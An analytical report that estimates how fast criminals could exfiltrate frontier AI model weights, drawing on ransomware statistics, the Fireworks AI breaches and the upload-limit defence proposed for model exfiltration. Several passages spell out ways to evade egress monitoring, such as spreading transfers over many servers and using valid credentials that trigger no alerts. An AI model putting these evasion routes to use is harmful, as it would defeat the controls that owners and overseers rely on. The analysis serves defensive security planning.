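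Either theft could be far smaller than claimed and still exceed the size of a frontier model. One percent of the lower Telus claim is 7 TB, which is more than the largest plausible frontier model, and 0.1% of the Tianjin claim is 10 TB. Taking 10 TB over the same six months would require an average of only about 5 Mbit/s. It is therefore fairly likely, though not proven, that at least one of the two thefts exceeded the size of a frontier model. Telus has confirmed that it lost data but not how much, and intruders sometimes take only a few gigabytes. Claims can also be false, so even a small percentage of one is not a safe minimum. LockBit, for example, named the wrong victim when it claimed to have stolen data from the Federal Reserve.

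### Services built to send data out

In all four cases, the data was in a system built to send large amounts of it to people elsewhere, so the thieves did not have to create their own way to move it out. MOVEit sends files to business partners. Snowflake and BigQuery let customers download query results, which can be entire tables. A supercomputing centre has to send clients the output of the simulations they ordered.

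Normal traffic also made the thefts harder to recognize. If a MOVEit server normally sends 200 GB a day to a few hundred partners, a theft of 60 GB raises that day's traffic by 30%, but end-of-month payroll files could cause the same increase. The destination will be new, but a busy server may get new partners every week. Alarms on volume or destination would often go off for innocent reasons, and staff would learn to ignore them. Stolen passwords make the problem worse. Coveware found that in late 2025 intruders in general were mostly logging in through access that companies had set up for legitimate use, rather than defeating a security control.

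The resemblance to normal use is limited, since an analyst at Advance Auto Parts might download a table every day but would rarely download 3 TB of tables from an unfamiliar address. A daily download limit on each account might have stopped such a theft or at least slowed it. None of the published reports on the four cases describes thieves getting past such a limit. The cases show that criminals can move a lot of data when few controls restrict them, but not how well the same groups would do against a developer that limits outgoing traffic.

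It is much harder to steal a terabyte unnoticed from a server that normally sends out only text. If one server running a large model produces 5,000 tokens per second for all its users together, at about four bytes per token, it sends 20 kB of text per second, or 0.16 Mbit/s. Formatting and encryption add to this, so a generous estimate might be ten times as much, or 1.6 Mbit/s. A thief copying weights from that server at 1 Gbit/s would multiply its outgoing traffic by more than 600. Normal use would not cause such a jump, so a simple alarm could catch it with few false alerts.

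This advantage depends on where the developer measures traffic. Cary's account of Tianjin suggests how a thief might try to get around it. If he controlled 1,000 such servers and sent 1 Mbit/s from each, he could copy a 2.5 TB model at 1 Gbit/s in under six hours. The traffic from each server would rise by only about 60%, which might look like a normal busy period. The developer would have a better chance of noticing if it added up the traffic from all the servers and compared the total with the number of tokens they had produced, because those tokens would not account for the extra gigabit per second.

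Other machines besides the servers that answer users also hold copies of the weights. Whenever a developer starts the model on a new machine, that machine has to load the weights, usually from a central store. If 100 machines each load a 2.5 TB model in one day, the store legitimately sends out 250 TB. Inside the developer's network, the store is much like a MOVEit server, because it is built to send out complete copies quickly. A thief with the password of an engineer who is allowed to read the store could make one more copy without attracting attention.

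He would still have to move that copy from the internal network to the internet. Heavy internal traffic does not help him much if the store and the machines around it can reach the internet only through a few narrow, closely watched connections. But if engineers can send large files from the same environment to a cloud account, a backup service or a partner company, he can use that route, and his copy would be one large transfer among many. Such routes are common in research organizations, which regularly exchange data sets and test results of many gigabytes. A developer that wants to benefit from the small size of its text output therefore has to keep the weights, and every machine that can read them, away from the systems it uses to send large files.

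## How much ransomware groups take from one victim, and how fast

Most ransomware thefts are smaller than a frontier model. A typical victim loses a few hundred gigabytes, while one runnable copy of a frontier model is probably 2 to 3 TB. However, a minority of victims lose several terabytes.

### Averages from leak sites

BlackFog, a security company, put the average theft per victim at 528 GB in the third quarter of 2025 (*The State of Ransomware Q3 2025*, 2025), about 423 GB in the fourth (*The State of Ransomware Q4 2025*), 743 GB in the first quarter of 2026 (BlackFog, 2026), and 508 GB in the second (*Beneath The Surface*, 2026). The four quarterly figures average about 550 GB, a little over a fifth of the size of a 2.5 TB model.

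These averages cover what BlackFog calls undisclosed attacks, in which a group names a victim on its leak site but the victim has not announced the attack. BlackFog counted 2,160 of them in the first quarter of 2026 and 2,027 in the second. Many listings do not state a volume, and in the third quarter of 2025 BlackFog had only 449 that did. The volumes are mostly the thieves' own claims. The second-quarter report attributes the average to leak sites, although a method note in the first-quarter release mentions data from BlackFog's software at hundreds of organizations, which might suggest that the company measured the thefts itself.

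One very large claim can change such an average a lot. With 449 listings, a single claimed theft of 100 TB would add more than 220 GB to the average, which is more than two-thirds of the rise from 423 to 743 GB between the first and second quarters of 2026. The rise is therefore weak evidence that the typical theft grew.

Zscaler, another security company, reports in its *ThreatLabz 2025 Ransomware Report* (2025) that ten groups took a total of 238.5 TB from April 2024 to March 2025, 92.7% more than in the year before. But Zscaler left a single theft of 100 TB, the largest in its data, out of the earlier year. With that theft included, the rise would have been less than 7%.

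The total for the following year was 896 TB, according to Zscaler's *ThreatLabz Ransomware Report* (2026). The comparison with the earlier total of 238.5 TB is uncertain because the two may cover different groups. According to Hinton's *Ransomware Victim Counts Held Flat. The Stolen Data Didn't* (2026), the newer total covers the ten groups that leaked the most. Hinton also reports that nine of the 15 groups with the most victims were new to Zscaler's ranking.

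Zscaler counted 7,366 victims on leak sites that year across all groups. The ten groups can't have had more victims than that, so they took at least 122 GB per victim on average. If they had half of the victims, the average would be 243 GB. Several of the ten averaged more than a terabyte per victim.

BlackFog's average is probably too high for the typical listed victim. If all 2,160 victims in the first quarter of 2026 had lost 743 GB, the total would be about 1,600 TB, nearly twice what Zscaler found for the ten groups that stole the most data in a whole year. The two companies may count differently, but a simpler explanation is that groups tend to state a volume when they have stolen a lot of data. If so, the average across all listed victims could be well below 500 GB.

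### Medians and the largest thefts

Zscaler's 2025 report gives the median amount of data stolen per victim for some ransomware groups, a measure that a few huge thefts do not distort.

| Group | Period | Total taken | Mean per victim | Median per victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RansomHub | April 2024 to March 2025 | 22.4 TB | not given | 118 GB |
| Hunters International | October 2023 to mid-2025 | nearly 160 TB | 698 GB | 317 GB |
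| World Leaks | from May 2025 | over 25 TB | 769 GB | 452 GB |
| RansomHouse | April 2024 to March 2025 | 31.6 TB | not given | 500 GB |
| Dark Angels | April 2024 to March 2025 | not given | not given | 5 TB |

Hunters International's mean theft is more than twice its median, so a few very large thefts account for much of its total. At most 28% of its victims can have lost 2.5 TB or more, the amount of data in a frontier model, because a larger share would by itself push the mean above 698 GB.

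A closer estimate requires an assumption about how the volumes are spread. A common choice for quantities such as file sizes and insurance losses is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve. For that distribution,

mean ÷ median = e^(σ²/2)

where σ measures how widely the logarithms vary. Hunters International's figures give a σ of about 1.26, and about 5% of its victims would then have lost more than 2.5 TB. That is about a dozen of the roughly 230 victims that its total and mean imply. For its successor World Leaks, σ is about 1.03 and the share is also about 5%. In both cases, about a fifth of the victims would have lost more than 1 TB. The real distribution may have a different shape, and the estimate is least reliable for the largest thefts.

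Dark Angels is the exception among these groups. It attacks a small number of large companies, and its median of 5 TB per victim is close to the top of the likely range for a frontier model, so most model files would not be unusually large for it to steal. The median was 2.15 TB a year earlier, but with so few victims it can change a lot from year to year.

RansomHub had the most victims in the 2025 report, 833, but its median theft was only 118 GB. Its total of 22.4 TB covers at most 380 victims, fewer than half of those it named, which confirms that the volume data is incomplete. With a median of 118 GB, at least half of the victims counted lost 118 GB or more, so the average was at least 59 GB per victim.

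Two thefts in the second quarter of 2026 were larger than the weights of the largest plausible frontier model, if the reported volumes are right. BlackFog reports that a group called World Leaks exposed about 7.7 TB of Los Angeles police records taken from a file-sharing system run by the City Attorney's Office. Another group, Nitrogen, claimed to have taken about 8 TB, in 11 million files, from the electronics manufacturer Foxconn.

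Most claims are smaller. BlackFog's *The State Of Ransomware 2026* (2026) describes attacks that came to light in October, including seven in which a group claimed to have stolen a specific amount of data. These claims ranged from 4.36 GB from the airline FlyDubai to about 900 GB from an Egyptian university, with a median of 344 GB.

### What the listings leave out

Victims who pay quickly may never appear on a leak site. In the second quarter of 2026, victims paid in 19% of the cases Coveware handled, according to Coveware by Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026). For data theft without encryption, the share was 15%, a figure Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* also reports. IDM's *Ransom Payments Surge as Ransomware Groups Multiply* gives a rate of 24% for 2025, based on cases the consultancy S-RM handled.

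Including the victims missing from the listings would probably not change the estimates much. If a fifth of all victims paid and disappeared from the listings, and they had lost twice as much data on average as the rest, the true average would be 20% higher than the listed one. The typical theft would still be well under a terabyte.

Exaggerated claims could have a larger effect in the opposite direction, by inflating the figures. In October 2026, the Barracuda group said it had stolen 660 GB from Croatia's agriculture ministry. The ministry at first denied losing any data, then confirmed that someone had accessed the names, identification numbers and e-mail addresses of registered beekeepers. At one kilobyte per person, 660 GB would hold the details of 660 million people, so Barracuda must have taken a great deal besides the register, or much less than it claimed.

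### How often ransomware attacks involve theft

Incident responders see the victim's own systems, so their case records are better evidence than leak sites, though the records are more useful for measuring how often theft occurs than how much data is taken. Google's responders suspected data theft in 77% of the ransomware intrusions they analysed in 2025, up from 57% in 2024, according to VPNCentral's *Google warns ransomware actors are shifting tactics as profits fall*. Google cautions that its data comes mainly from Mandiant's cases and is only a sample of ransomware activity worldwide. The intruders deployed ransomware in all of these cases, so the figure excludes groups that steal data without ever encrypting anything.

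Other responders report similar shares. Coveware found theft in 76% of its cases in the second quarter of 2026, and S-RM found it in 80% of the ransomware attacks it handled in 2025. Coveware warns that its cases are not representative, but the three firms work for different clients and their figures agree closely. A true share of roughly three quarters to four fifths is therefore fairly believable, at least for companies that hire professional help.

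Figures from public reports differ more. BlackFog reports data theft in 97% of attacks that became public in the second quarter of 2026, a share that may be high because laws often require victims to announce an attack when it exposes personal data. The software company Rubrik found data theft in 67% of 2,931 incidents for which public reports described the extortion, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Recovery Takes 20 Days for the Typical Victim, Report Finds* (2026). Rubrik's share may be lower because early reports often describe the disruption before anyone knows whether data was stolen.

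### How fast the data leaves

Ransomware groups may state on a leak site how much data they took, but they seldom say how long the copying took. It can't have taken longer than the intruders were in the network. ExtraHop, which sells network monitoring, surveyed more than 1,800 security and IT leaders at organizations with over 1,000 employees. *Ransomware victims spot attacks only after data theft* (Tarre, 2026) reports that ransomware attackers had been inside for an average of nearly two and a half weeks before anyone detected them.

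Individual cases vary around that figure. BlackFog's October list includes intruders who had access to a medical billing company for ten days and to a hospital operator in Georgia for 17 days. A group called FulcrumSec said it had spent more than two months inside the drug company Novo Nordisk and taken about 1.3 TB. If both claims are true, it needed an average transfer rate of no more than 2 Mbit/s.

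Spreading BlackFog's second-quarter average of 508 GB evenly over 17 days would require 2.8 Mbit/s. Real thefts are usually more concentrated, because intruders spend much of their time exploring the network and looking for valuable files. A fast theft might take a day, or a single night when few staff are at work. The table applies these speeds to files of 1.4 TB and 5.6 TB, the calculated sizes of Kimi K3 at 4 and 16 bits. The one-day and eight-hour periods are assumptions and do not come from measured cases.

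| Pace of the theft | Average rate | 1.4 TB file | 5.6 TB file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 TB in 60 days (Novo Nordisk claim) | 2.0 Mbit/s | 65 days | 258 days |
| 508 GB in 17 days | 2.8 Mbit/s | 47 days | 187 days |
| 508 GB in one day | 47 Mbit/s | 2.8 days | 11 days |
| 508 GB in eight hours | 141 Mbit/s | 22 hours | 3.7 days |

A group that takes half a terabyte a day would need about three days to copy the smaller file and a week and a half to copy the larger one. That is a long time to copy without interruption, but it is less than the average two and a half weeks before detection. At the slow average rates, a group would need between six weeks and several months, far longer than most intruders go unnoticed.

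These rates are the minimum the thieves needed to take what they took, so their top speed may have been higher. Even the overnight theft would use only about a seventh of a 1 Gbit/s connection, which at full speed would transfer the 5.6 TB file in 12.4 hours. Thieves who wanted a larger file could often send it faster, at a greater risk of being noticed.

Coveware by Veeam describes members of the Silent Ransom Group who walked into law offices posing as IT staff and got access to employees' computers. The group sends client files to an outside location or copies them to a flash drive, which avoids the network. A portable drive that writes 100 megabytes per second could store 1.4 TB in just under four hours.

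### How often companies notice

Tarre reports that 49% of ransomware victims in ExtraHop's survey detected the attack only after data had been stolen. For 14% of victims, the first sign was the ransom demand, up from 6% a year earlier. Those 14% are probably part of the 49%, in which case another 35% found out after the theft in some other way, for example when their files became encrypted. ExtraHop has a commercial reason to emphasize missed attacks, and managers may not remember exactly when they learned of the attack or the theft.

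The 49% figure probably understates how often companies that lost data noticed too late, because some ransomware victims lose none. If data was stolen in 76% to 80% of attacks, as Coveware and S-RM found, then more than 60% of the victims who lost data noticed too late, and fewer than 40% can have caught the transfer while it was under way. The share who caught it is probably lower still, since some victims will have noticed the malware or a suspicious login before any copying began. This estimate is rough because it combines a survey of large companies with case records from companies of all sizes.

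ExtraHop's figures for manufacturers come closer to measuring detection during the transfer. *Report Unveils New Threats to Data* says that 19% of the manufacturers did not recognize the attack until data was already leaving. But the article's subheading describes the same companies as noticing after the theft, so the 19% may include some that noticed only once the theft was complete. The article also doesn't say whether the companies detected the attacks through unusual traffic.

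Many victims still do not know what they lost. In S-RM's cases, 60% of ransomware victims communicated with the attackers, often to find out what data had been taken. Companies that had to ask probably had no useful record of their outgoing traffic. Only 22% of the ransomware victims had fully installed and actively monitored endpoint detection, software that watches individual computers for signs of an attack. Endpoint detection does a different job from monitoring outgoing traffic, but companies that neglect one are likely to neglect both.

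Some victims had monitoring that failed. When ExtraHop (2026) asked what delays the detection or investigation of a critical alert, 30% of respondents said their systems had raised an alert but staff, tired of constant alerts, had initially given it a low priority. Monitoring was missing or incomplete for the 26% who lacked logs for the type of connection the attackers had used, and for the 27% who had not established what normal activity looked like, so unusual activity did not stand out. Respondents could evidently choose more than one answer, and the question covered attacks in general, so these figures do not show what share of data-theft victims lacked monitoring and what share had monitoring that failed.

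The most common answer, at 41%, was that attackers had used encrypted connections, while 38% said the activity had resembled legitimate work. Ransomware groups commonly use ordinary file-copying and cloud-storage software, and Coveware by Veeam notes that these transfers blend in with normal traffic. Encryption hides a file's contents but does not make the file smaller, so a monitor that only counts bytes can still detect a terabyte sent over an encrypted connection.

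Whether a theft stands out depends on the company's normal traffic and how quickly the thief takes the data. The median victim in Coveware's second-quarter cases had 750 employees. If each employee normally sends out 200 MB a day, the company's outgoing traffic is 150 GB a day. A theft of 508 GB in one night would equal more than three days of normal traffic, and even a simple volume alarm should catch it. Spread over 17 days, the same theft would raise daily traffic by only 20%, which could pass for a busy period. Taking a 2.5 TB model over 17 days would almost double the company's traffic. To keep the increase to 20%, the theft would have to last 83 days, nearly five times as long as the average ransomware attacker stays undetected.

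## What criminals have taken from AI companies

Criminals who broke into AI companies and their suppliers in 2025 and 2026 got customer records, access keys, source code and, in one case, access to some incomplete model weights. Those weights belonged to customers of Fireworks AI, which runs open-weight models for other companies and fine-tunes them on those companies' data. Nobody has publicly confirmed a criminal theft of the weights of a frontier developer's flagship model.

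### Two break-ins at Fireworks AI

On 6 October 2026, Fireworks found that someone was misusing its internal credentials. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) summarizes the company's first bulletin. The intruder had read environment variables (settings a program loads when it starts) from a limited number of customer accounts. Customers had stored access keys in these variables for jobs that tested their models. Fireworks said at the time that it had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets or training data. It has not disclosed how the intruder got the credentials.

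The second break-in came through a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The provider had a security incident on 23 October. The next day, an intruder used it to reach those machines and run an unauthorized program, which exposed more customer data. Fireworks says it detected and stopped the attack the same day. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the breach included tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026).

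Fireworks suspects a criminal group that resells stolen access to AI models. Bloomberg reports that the company tied this group to the early October incident and did not identify anyone for the later one. Other outlets say Fireworks suspects the group in both incidents.

### Which weights, and whether anyone copied them

Fireworks published a fuller notice on 9 November, after the security firm Palo Alto Networks helped it investigate. Claims Journal quotes the notice as saying "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", while ITPro's *Thousands of driver's licenses exposed in Uber data breach* quotes "incomplete model weights and datasets". Both quotations may be accurate, since a company can describe its findings in both the text of a notice and a list of affected data. According to both reports, the damage was limited to a small number of customers.

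Not all reports of the break-ins mention model weights. Cybernews' *Uber data breach exposes thousands of drivers’ licenses* reports that they compromised "model weights and datasets", which sounds like the theft of finished models. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, mentions only "datasets and other AI-related data", which is broad enough to include weights and so does not contradict the other reports.

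The weights were probably taken in the first incident. Claims Journal, ITPro and David place them there, as does Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026), a blog post whose author read the whole notice. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, lists model weights among the stolen data but describes only the events of 23 and 24 October, so it seems to have merged the incidents. However, Fireworks did not specify what the "additional customer data impact" of 24 October was, and it could also have included weights.

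It is less clear whether anyone copied the weights out. Fireworks wrote of an "impact" on the data, which could mean the intruder opened the files, downloaded them, or only had permission to read them. ITPro used the word "accessed". *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, also describes illegal access in its text, but a heading says the weights leaked. The cautious reading is that an intruder reached some weights and may have taken them.

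Fireworks has not publicly explained what made the models incomplete. They may have come from unfinished training runs, which is how the Chinese report translates the phrase. The intruder may also have reached only some of a model's files. Or the files may have been adapters, small add-ons that fine-tuning can produce instead of a changed copy of the whole model.

An adapter can be hundreds of times smaller than the model it modifies. In a common method called LoRA, the original weights stay as they are. For each large table of weights *W*, with *d* rows and *k* columns, training produces two thin tables, *B* with *d* rows and *r* columns and *A* with *r* rows and *k* columns. The customized model then uses

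*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

The adapter therefore stores *r*(*d* + *k*) numbers instead of *dk*. If *d* and *k* are both 8,192 and *r* is 16, it stores 262,144 numbers instead of 67 million, or 1/256 as many. At the same ratio, a 70-billion-parameter model, which takes up 140 GB at 16 bits, would have an adapter of about 0.55 GB.

An adapter does nothing without the model it was made for, so an adapter for a closed frontier model would be of little use to a thief who did not also have the model. If the model is open-weight, however, a thief can download it for free and needs to steal only the adapter, which takes 44 seconds to send at 100 Mbit/s. File size therefore gives almost no protection to a company whose product is an adapter for an open-weight model.

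Fireworks has published no data volume for either incident, and Bloomberg's "tens of thousands of files" can't be converted into one without the file sizes. Fifty thousand files would total 5 GB at 100 kB each, or 500 GB at 10 MB each. A high file count also doesn't indicate that a large model was among them, because a frontier model can consist of few files. The published copy of Kimi K3 has 118.

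### Uber, Notion and Cursor

Three Fireworks customers have described their losses more specifically than Fireworks has. Their accounts show that a thief can do serious damage without moving much data.

On 7 October, an intruder used stolen credentials to read images of driver's licences, and text extracted from them, in a cloud storage area that Uber had set up for the work Fireworks did for it. Bot Mutiny counted 7,870 affected drivers in the first notices in three states, and ITPro later found at least 16,236. Inc. Russia reports that Uber is notifying almost 150,000. If each of those drivers had one 1 MB image, the images would total about 150 GB, or 6% of a 2.5 TB model.

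Uber's monitoring failed to detect the intruder, its lawyers told Iowa's attorney general in a filing quoted by ITPro. Uber's own cloud security team oversaw the storage area, and alerting was switched on. But the intruder had valid credentials and used data flows opened by the compromise of the supplier's system, so "no alerts were triggered".

Uber did not disclose what triggered its alerts. Alerts triggered by failed logins or unfamiliar software could not have caught an intruder with a working password, however much he downloaded. If the alerts were based on bytes transferred, the licence data may have been too small to stand out in an area built to supply a contractor. The case is therefore good evidence that valid credentials can defeat alerts, but weak evidence about how well an alarm set to catch a transfer of several terabytes would work.

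The intruder read Uber's data the day after Fireworks discovered the misuse of its credentials, and Uber cut its connections to Fireworks on 9 October, when Fireworks warned it. Two days at 1 Gbit/s are enough to transfer 21.6 TB, several times the size of the largest plausible frontier model. A developer that learns of a break-in at a supplier only when the supplier warns it could lose a complete model before then, unless something else slows the transfer.

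Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, used Fireworks to sort customers' conversations with its AI assistant by topic or type, so that customers could see how they were using the assistant. Fireworks first contacted Notion about the incident on 2 November, but the two companies did not settle which data was involved until 8 November. The data included transcripts of those conversations. *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the theft affected fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces and that most transcripts could not be traced to anyone. Notion has advised affected customers to replace any passwords they had pasted into a conversation.

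Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, had given Fireworks a key to a storage area holding records of its AI agents' actions. According to David, some of those records contained credentials that Cursor had not removed. An attacker used the credentials to replace an extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, with a tampered version. Cursor's extension marketplace served the tampered version for about 11 hours on 29 October. Cursor says it blocked the last of the attacker's activity on 1 November.

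A key is typically a line of text of about a hundred characters, too small for any limit on outgoing volume to stop. In Cursor's case, one key led to more credentials, which let the attacker change software that other programmers install. Someone who wanted a developer's weights might well start the same way, using a few small thefts to learn where the weights are and how to read them, and make the large transfer only at the end. David cautions that no public statement confirms that a single intruder was responsible for all three customers' losses.

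Fireworks was one of many targets that autumn. The security firm Wiz counted at least 14 platforms for AI developers that reported incidents between October and early November, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026). In several of the incidents, the attackers were looking for keys to AI models. Wiz found no flaw common to all the platforms and too little evidence to blame one group.

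These thefts suggest why criminals may not bother with weights. Someone with a stolen key can use a frontier model at the victim's expense, without moving terabytes of data or finding a cluster of processors. But the victim can cancel the key, and the developer's safeguards still apply, so weights are worth the extra trouble mainly to a thief who wants to keep the model permanently or remove its safeguards.

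### Mistral AI and OpenAI

In May 2026, criminals offered to sell about 5 GB of source code from Mistral AI for $25,000. Mistral denied that the theft had affected its core code repositories.

Five gigabytes is 0.2% of a 2.5 TB model and takes 40 seconds to send at 1 Gbit/s. It is about 2% of the size of Mistral Small 4, one of the company's smaller models, so the archive could not have contained a usable copy of that model or anything larger. Stolen code could still help a later thief, because it may reveal a model's architecture or contain passwords that programmers left in by mistake. Both are less likely if Mistral's denial is correct.

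The $25,000 price is weak evidence of what model weights would sell for. Mistral already publishes the weights of many of its models, and the seller may have hoped to earn more in total, since he could offer the same code to several buyers.

In November 2025, an intruder copied a dataset with names, e-mail addresses and approximate locations from Mixpanel, a supplier that analysed how people used OpenAI's website for developers. ITPro's *OpenAI hailed for ‘swift move’ in terminating Mixpanel ties after data breach* reports that OpenAI found no evidence of effects outside Mixpanel's systems. Mixpanel had no reason to hold OpenAI's model weights, so they were never within the intruder's reach.

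In the table, the sizes of the adapter and the licence images are the estimates above, and the Mistral figure is the amount of data the sellers offered.

| Item | Size | Time at 100 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|
| Access key | about 100 bytes | effectively none |
| Adapter for a 70-billion-parameter model | 0.55 GB | 44 seconds |
| Mistral source code | 5 GB | 6.7 minutes |
| Licence images of 150,000 drivers | 150 GB | 3.3 hours |
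| Frontier model | 2.5 TB | 2.3 days |

### Attacks on weights in place

Criminals can also hold weights to ransom without taking them. In July 2026, the security company Sysdig reported on criminal attacks, known as JADEPUFFER, against AI model files in storage.

Encrypting files in place requires almost no outgoing traffic. Ransomware usually creates a random key on the victim's machine and encrypts the files with it. It then encrypts that key with a public key built into the program, and only the attackers have the matching private key. The encrypted key takes up a few hundred bytes and can stay on the victim's disk until the victim pays. Only the responses to the attackers' commands have to leave the machine. Even if those came to 10 MB, they would be 1/250,000 of the size of a 2.5 TB model.

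Scrambling or deleting files happens on the victim's own storage, which is usually much faster than its internet connection. At 2 GB per second, a program could overwrite 2.5 TB in about 21 minutes. It could finish sooner by scrambling only part of each file, since a model with damaged blocks in every layer would probably produce nonsense. Deleting the files takes only one command. Caps on outgoing data and alarms for large transfers don't protect against any of this.

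Backups protect a model much better against destruction than against theft. A developer that serves a model to many users has copies on many machines, and an attacker would have to destroy all of them. Someone who runs an unmodified open-weight model can download it again. A thief only needs to read the files, but an attacker who wants to destroy them needs permission to change or delete them, which a company can deny to nearly everyone once the model is finished.

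Weights are most vulnerable when they exist in only one place, such as a small company's fine-tuned model or a training run whose checkpoints are all on the same storage system. If those weights are lost, the victim loses the money it spent on training since the last safe copy. For a frontier model with no backup, that could be the full cost of training, reportedly $78 million for GPT-4, though a large developer is very unlikely to keep only one copy.

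An attacker who has destroyed the files may also pretend to have kept a copy, to demand a second payment. Without a record of outgoing traffic, the victim has to guess whether this is true. If the model is 2.5 TB and the record shows that all network exits combined sent only 50 GB more than usual, the attacker can't have the whole model.

An attack that encrypts model weights without copying them can be expensive for the victim, but it does not give the attacker a model to run or sell.

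### What the absence of a confirmed theft is worth

In the best-known case of a large developer losing control of its weights, someone leaked Meta's LLaMA models as a torrent in March 2023, when Meta was sharing them only with approved researchers. The largest model had 65 billion parameters, or 130 GB at 16 bits each. Its spread shows that people will readily copy and host files of that size, but because the leak didn't involve a break-in, it is not evidence that criminals can get weights out of a protected environment.

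The lack of a confirmed theft since then is some evidence that stealing flagship weights is difficult or unattractive, but it is weak because there have been so few targets. Suppose that five developers had weights worth stealing over three years, which makes 15 company-years. If the chance of a successful theft from each company in each year is *p*, and the thefts are independent, the probability of seeing none is

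(1 − *p*)^15

This is still 5% when *p* is 18%. A clean record would therefore be compatible with a yearly risk of almost one in five per company, even if every theft became public. If only half of all thefts became public, it would be compatible with a risk of about 36%. The true risk may be far lower than either figure, but the record is too short to rule out a high one.

Some thefts would probably stay hidden. In early October, Fireworks had no evidence that anyone had reached its customers' models, but a month later it reported that someone had. It made that correction only after an outside investigation, and a company that never noticed a break-in would not order one. Many ransomware victims can't establish what data was taken from their networks, and a thief who wanted to use a model secretly would not send a ransom note that could prompt the developer to investigate.

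Companies also have less obligation to publish the loss of weights than the loss of personal data. State laws require companies to notify people whose licence details were stolen, so Uber's filings give the number of affected drivers in Rhode Island, which was 1,873. Those laws protect individuals, and model weights are not normally personal data. Fireworks has not published the number, names or size of the affected models. A frontier developer might tell the government and its largest customers about a theft but say little in public, since the news would alarm investors and might attract other thieves.

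The lack of public reports is better evidence about extortion than about other kinds of theft. A group that had stolen a flagship model and failed to get paid would have a strong reason to publicize the theft, and could prove it with a single file. If extortionists had stolen such models repeatedly, at least one case would probably have become public. But a developer could have paid early and kept the theft secret, and a buyer who wanted the weights for his own use would have no reason to disclose that he had them.

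## How long a cap on outgoing data would delay the theft of weights

Too few thefts from AI companies have become public to show how well file size protects weights. The delay from a cap on outgoing data is easier to calculate because it depends on only a few numbers. Ryan Greenblatt argued for such a cap in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. He argued that weights are very large while the text a model sends to its users is small, so a developer could limit uploads from the machines that run the model to a level that lets every answer through but makes copying the weights very slow.

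A cap still works after an intruder has broken in. Rinberg's *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (2026) gives the example of a processor whose only wire to the outside carries at most 100 GB a day. Someone with full control of that processor can't steal more than 100 GB a day, whatever software they install.

The device that enforces the cap only has to count bytes, so it can be much simpler than software that tries to recognize an attack. Greenblatt suggested a data centre with a single entrance for people and cables, and several independent devices to count the data leaving on the optical fibres. The upload cables would be too slow to carry a whole model quickly, even if every counter failed. Guards would search departing staff for storage devices.

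Greenblatt estimated about a 25% chance that a developer could use this method, at fairly low cost, to prevent anyone from getting the weights out without a physical break-in. He estimated about a 60% chance that upload limits and compressed answers would at least be a useful line of defence. He had spent 30 to 50 hours on the idea and wrote that he was not a security expert, so these odds are informed guesses.

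### File size divided by daily egress

The delay depends on one ratio:

days = file size ÷ permitted daily egress

A 3 TB file takes 30 days under a cap of 100 GB a day and 3 days under a cap of 1 TB a day. The lower cap averages 9.3 Mbit/s, less than a tenth of the speed of the slowest link in the earlier table of transfer times.

Customers use part of the cap, so a thief who wants to stay unnoticed has only the rest. If customers use a share *u*, the time becomes

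days = file size ÷ (cap × (1 − *u*))

When customers use 80% of a 100 GB cap, the thief has 20 GB a day and needs 150 days.

| Daily cap | 3 TB file, using the whole cap | 3 TB file, using only the spare 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 GB | 30 days | 150 days |
| 1 TB | 3 days | 15 days |
| 10 TB | 7 hours | 1.5 days |

A thief can copy the weights faster by using capacity that customers need. At 60 GB a day, the copy would take 50 days, but customers who need 80 GB a day would have only 40 GB left. Half of their answers would fail or arrive late, and they would complain long before the copy was complete.

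The developer has to set the cap above customers' average use, because demand varies over the day and sometimes jumps. The more spare capacity this leaves, the faster a thief can copy the weights without displacing customers' traffic. If customers used only 40% of the cap on average, a thief could take the other 60 GB a day and finish in 50 days. A limiter that allows short bursts but enforces a daily total needs less spare capacity than one that limits the speed in every second.

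### How much text popular services send

Greenblatt called the amount of text the main uncertainty in his proposal. He expected a developer's best model to handle at most 10 to 100 times as many tokens over its lifetime as it was trained on, and possibly far fewer, because if customers wanted more, the developer would do better to spend the money on training a better model. Under a rule of thumb called Chinchilla scaling, a developer trains on about 20 tokens for each parameter. Most of the tokens a model handles are input, which doesn't have to leave the data centre. He therefore thought the number of tokens sent out might be similar to the number of parameters.

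To test the idea, he imagined a 100 TB model two generations after GPT-4. It would write a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of the world's 8 billion people, or 8 × 10^14 tokens in all. If compression reduced each token to 0.1 bits, which he called optimistic, the books would take up 10 TB, a tenth of the model's size.

The main objection to a cap is that, by itself, it would now delay theft from a popular service by only about a day. Rinberg's post estimates that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text per day, all of which a cap must let through, and that a frontier model is also about 1 TB.

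Rinberg's estimate of 1 TB is rough and contains an arithmetic mistake. It starts from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models and handled about a trillion tokens a day in November 2025. Rinberg assumed two bytes per token, with the models writing half of the tokens, and guessed that OpenAI produces four times as much output as OpenRouter. Those assumptions give 4 TB, because a trillion tokens at two bytes each come to 2 TB, not the 500 GB in Rinberg's post. But Rinberg thought the models probably wrote fewer than half of the tokens, and a share of 10% would lower the result to 0.8 TB, so 1 TB is still plausible for that date.

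A commenter on the post suggested that each data centre produces 1 to 10 TB of text per day and that the model is also 1 to 10 TB. The text estimate was based on Google, which was processing about a quadrillion (10^15) tokens a month in July 2025. The commenter assumed that 10% of those tokens were output and that Google had ten data centres, then allowed for sixteenfold growth over the next eight months.

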